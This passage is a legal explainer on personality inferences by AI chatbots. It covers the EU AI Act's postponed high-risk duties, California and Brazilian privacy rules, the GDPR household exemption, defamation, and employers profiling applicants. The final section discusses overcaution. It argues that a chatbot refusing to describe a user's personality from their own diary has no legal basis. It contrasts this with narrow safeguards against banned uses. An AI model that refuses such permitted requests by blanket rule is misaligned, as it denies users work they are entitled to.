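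None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and education. It cites delays in technical standards as one reason. The duties will cover systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer who buys a screening tool in 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore avoid these duties indefinitely.

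### California's rules on psychological inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act comes closer to naming the Big Five than the GDPR does. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to profile someone's "psychological trends", predispositions, attitudes, intelligence and abilities. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business drew them from public sources. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm.

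The right to correct inaccurate information applies to inferences too. The right to deletion covers only what the business collected from the person. The Act mostly binds for-profit companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and companies that trade in large amounts of personal data. It protects job applicants as well as customers.

California's privacy regulator has added rules for technology that replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including hiring and university admissions. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to give people notice, a way to opt out and an explanation of how the technology reached its result. A company avoids these duties if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. It also doesn't have to offer an opt-out from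 hiring technology that it uses only to assess ability to do the job, if the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

Separate employment rules, in effect since October 2025, also cover systems that only assist a human decision. They clarify that the state's discrimination law applies to automated tools, such as tests that measure an applicant's personality. Employers must keep the related records for four years.

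Brazil's data protection law mentions personality even more directly. It lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions meant to define "aspects of their personality". The law doesn't require a human to do the review.

### A user asks about their own diary

The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", such as reading one's own diary, even if the diary describes a sister or a former partner. The AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and California's privacy law is aimed at businesses.

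The company that runs the chatbot has no such exemption. It needs a legal basis for storing the diary, and if it saves a note that the user fears failure, the user can ask to see the note and have it corrected. Calling the answer speculation changes nothing for the user, who was free to ask for a confident answer, but it could help the company defend a stored note as accurate.

### A user asks about a date's messages

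The household exemption usually also covers asking a model about a date, even though the date hasn't agreed and might object strongly. The man who had ChatGPT write eight pages about Jemima Kelly probably needed no legal basis under the GDPR if he did it out of private curiosity. The exemption would not cover a journalist who did the same for an article, though special rules for journalism might help.

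The user can lose the exemption by sharing the result. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer posted details about her colleagues on a public web page, including one colleague's foot injury. The Court of Justice held that making information available to an indefinite number of people is not a household activity. Posting a date's "high neuroticism" on a public forum would be similar, but showing it to one friend normally wouldn't be. The AI Act's exclusion for personal use also doesn't cover crimes such as stalking.

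Data protection law applies in the same way whether the user posts the label as a fact or as a guess. The distinction can matter in a defamation claim, because many legal systems treat opinions more leniently than false statements of fact. But adding "I'm only speculating" is not a complete defence. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a statement phrased as an opinion can still be defamatory if it implies a false fact.

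### An employer runs applicants' statements through a model

In the EU, the GDPR already requires the employer to tell applicants about the profiling and to have a legal basis for it. Consent is a weak basis, because applicants who want the job can't easily say no. The employer could rely on its legitimate interests, but would have to show that the profiling was necessary. That would be difficult with labels that match self-reports about 60% of the time. If the model's errors also differ between men and women, as some tests have found, the employer may be breaking discrimination law too.

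Suppose the model scores 1,000 applicants on conscientiousness, the employer automatically rejects the lowest 500, and a recruiter reads the other applications. The rejected applicants have a strong case under Article 22 because nobody read their applications, and in California they would be entitled to notice from January 2027. If the recruiter reads all 1,000 applications and gives the scores little weight, both sets of rules on automated decisions probably don't apply. The EU's high-risk rules would still apply from December 2027 to any system they cover, because they don't depend on who makes the final decision.

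Calling a personality label speculative is no defence. The Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's scores as profiling even though they were only probabilities. An employer who calls its labels speculative may even weaken its case, since in the EU it has to argue that they were necessary, or in California that the technology works.

### Whether a chatbot has to refuse

Neither EU nor California law has a general rule requiring chatbots to refuse to infer someone's personality. Most of the duties fall on the organisation that uses the answer, and an employer can break the law by using a reply that a curious friend could use lawfully.

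Providers have some responsibility for what their customers do. The European Commission expects them to build in safeguards against foreseeable uses that the AI Act bans, where feasible and proportionate. It accepts that a provider often can't tell what a user intends, particularly when a ban depends on a specific purpose such as predicting crime. Clear terms of use and action against known misuse may then be enough. Refusing to rate citizens' trustworthiness for a city government would be a sensible safeguard, but a blanket refusal to discuss personality goes well beyond that.

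Since 2 December 2026, the EU's amended AI Act has banned systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The EU lists "refusal training" among the possible steps. It has no comparable rule for personality inference, so these laws give a chatbot no reason to refuse when someone asks it to describe their personality from their own diary.
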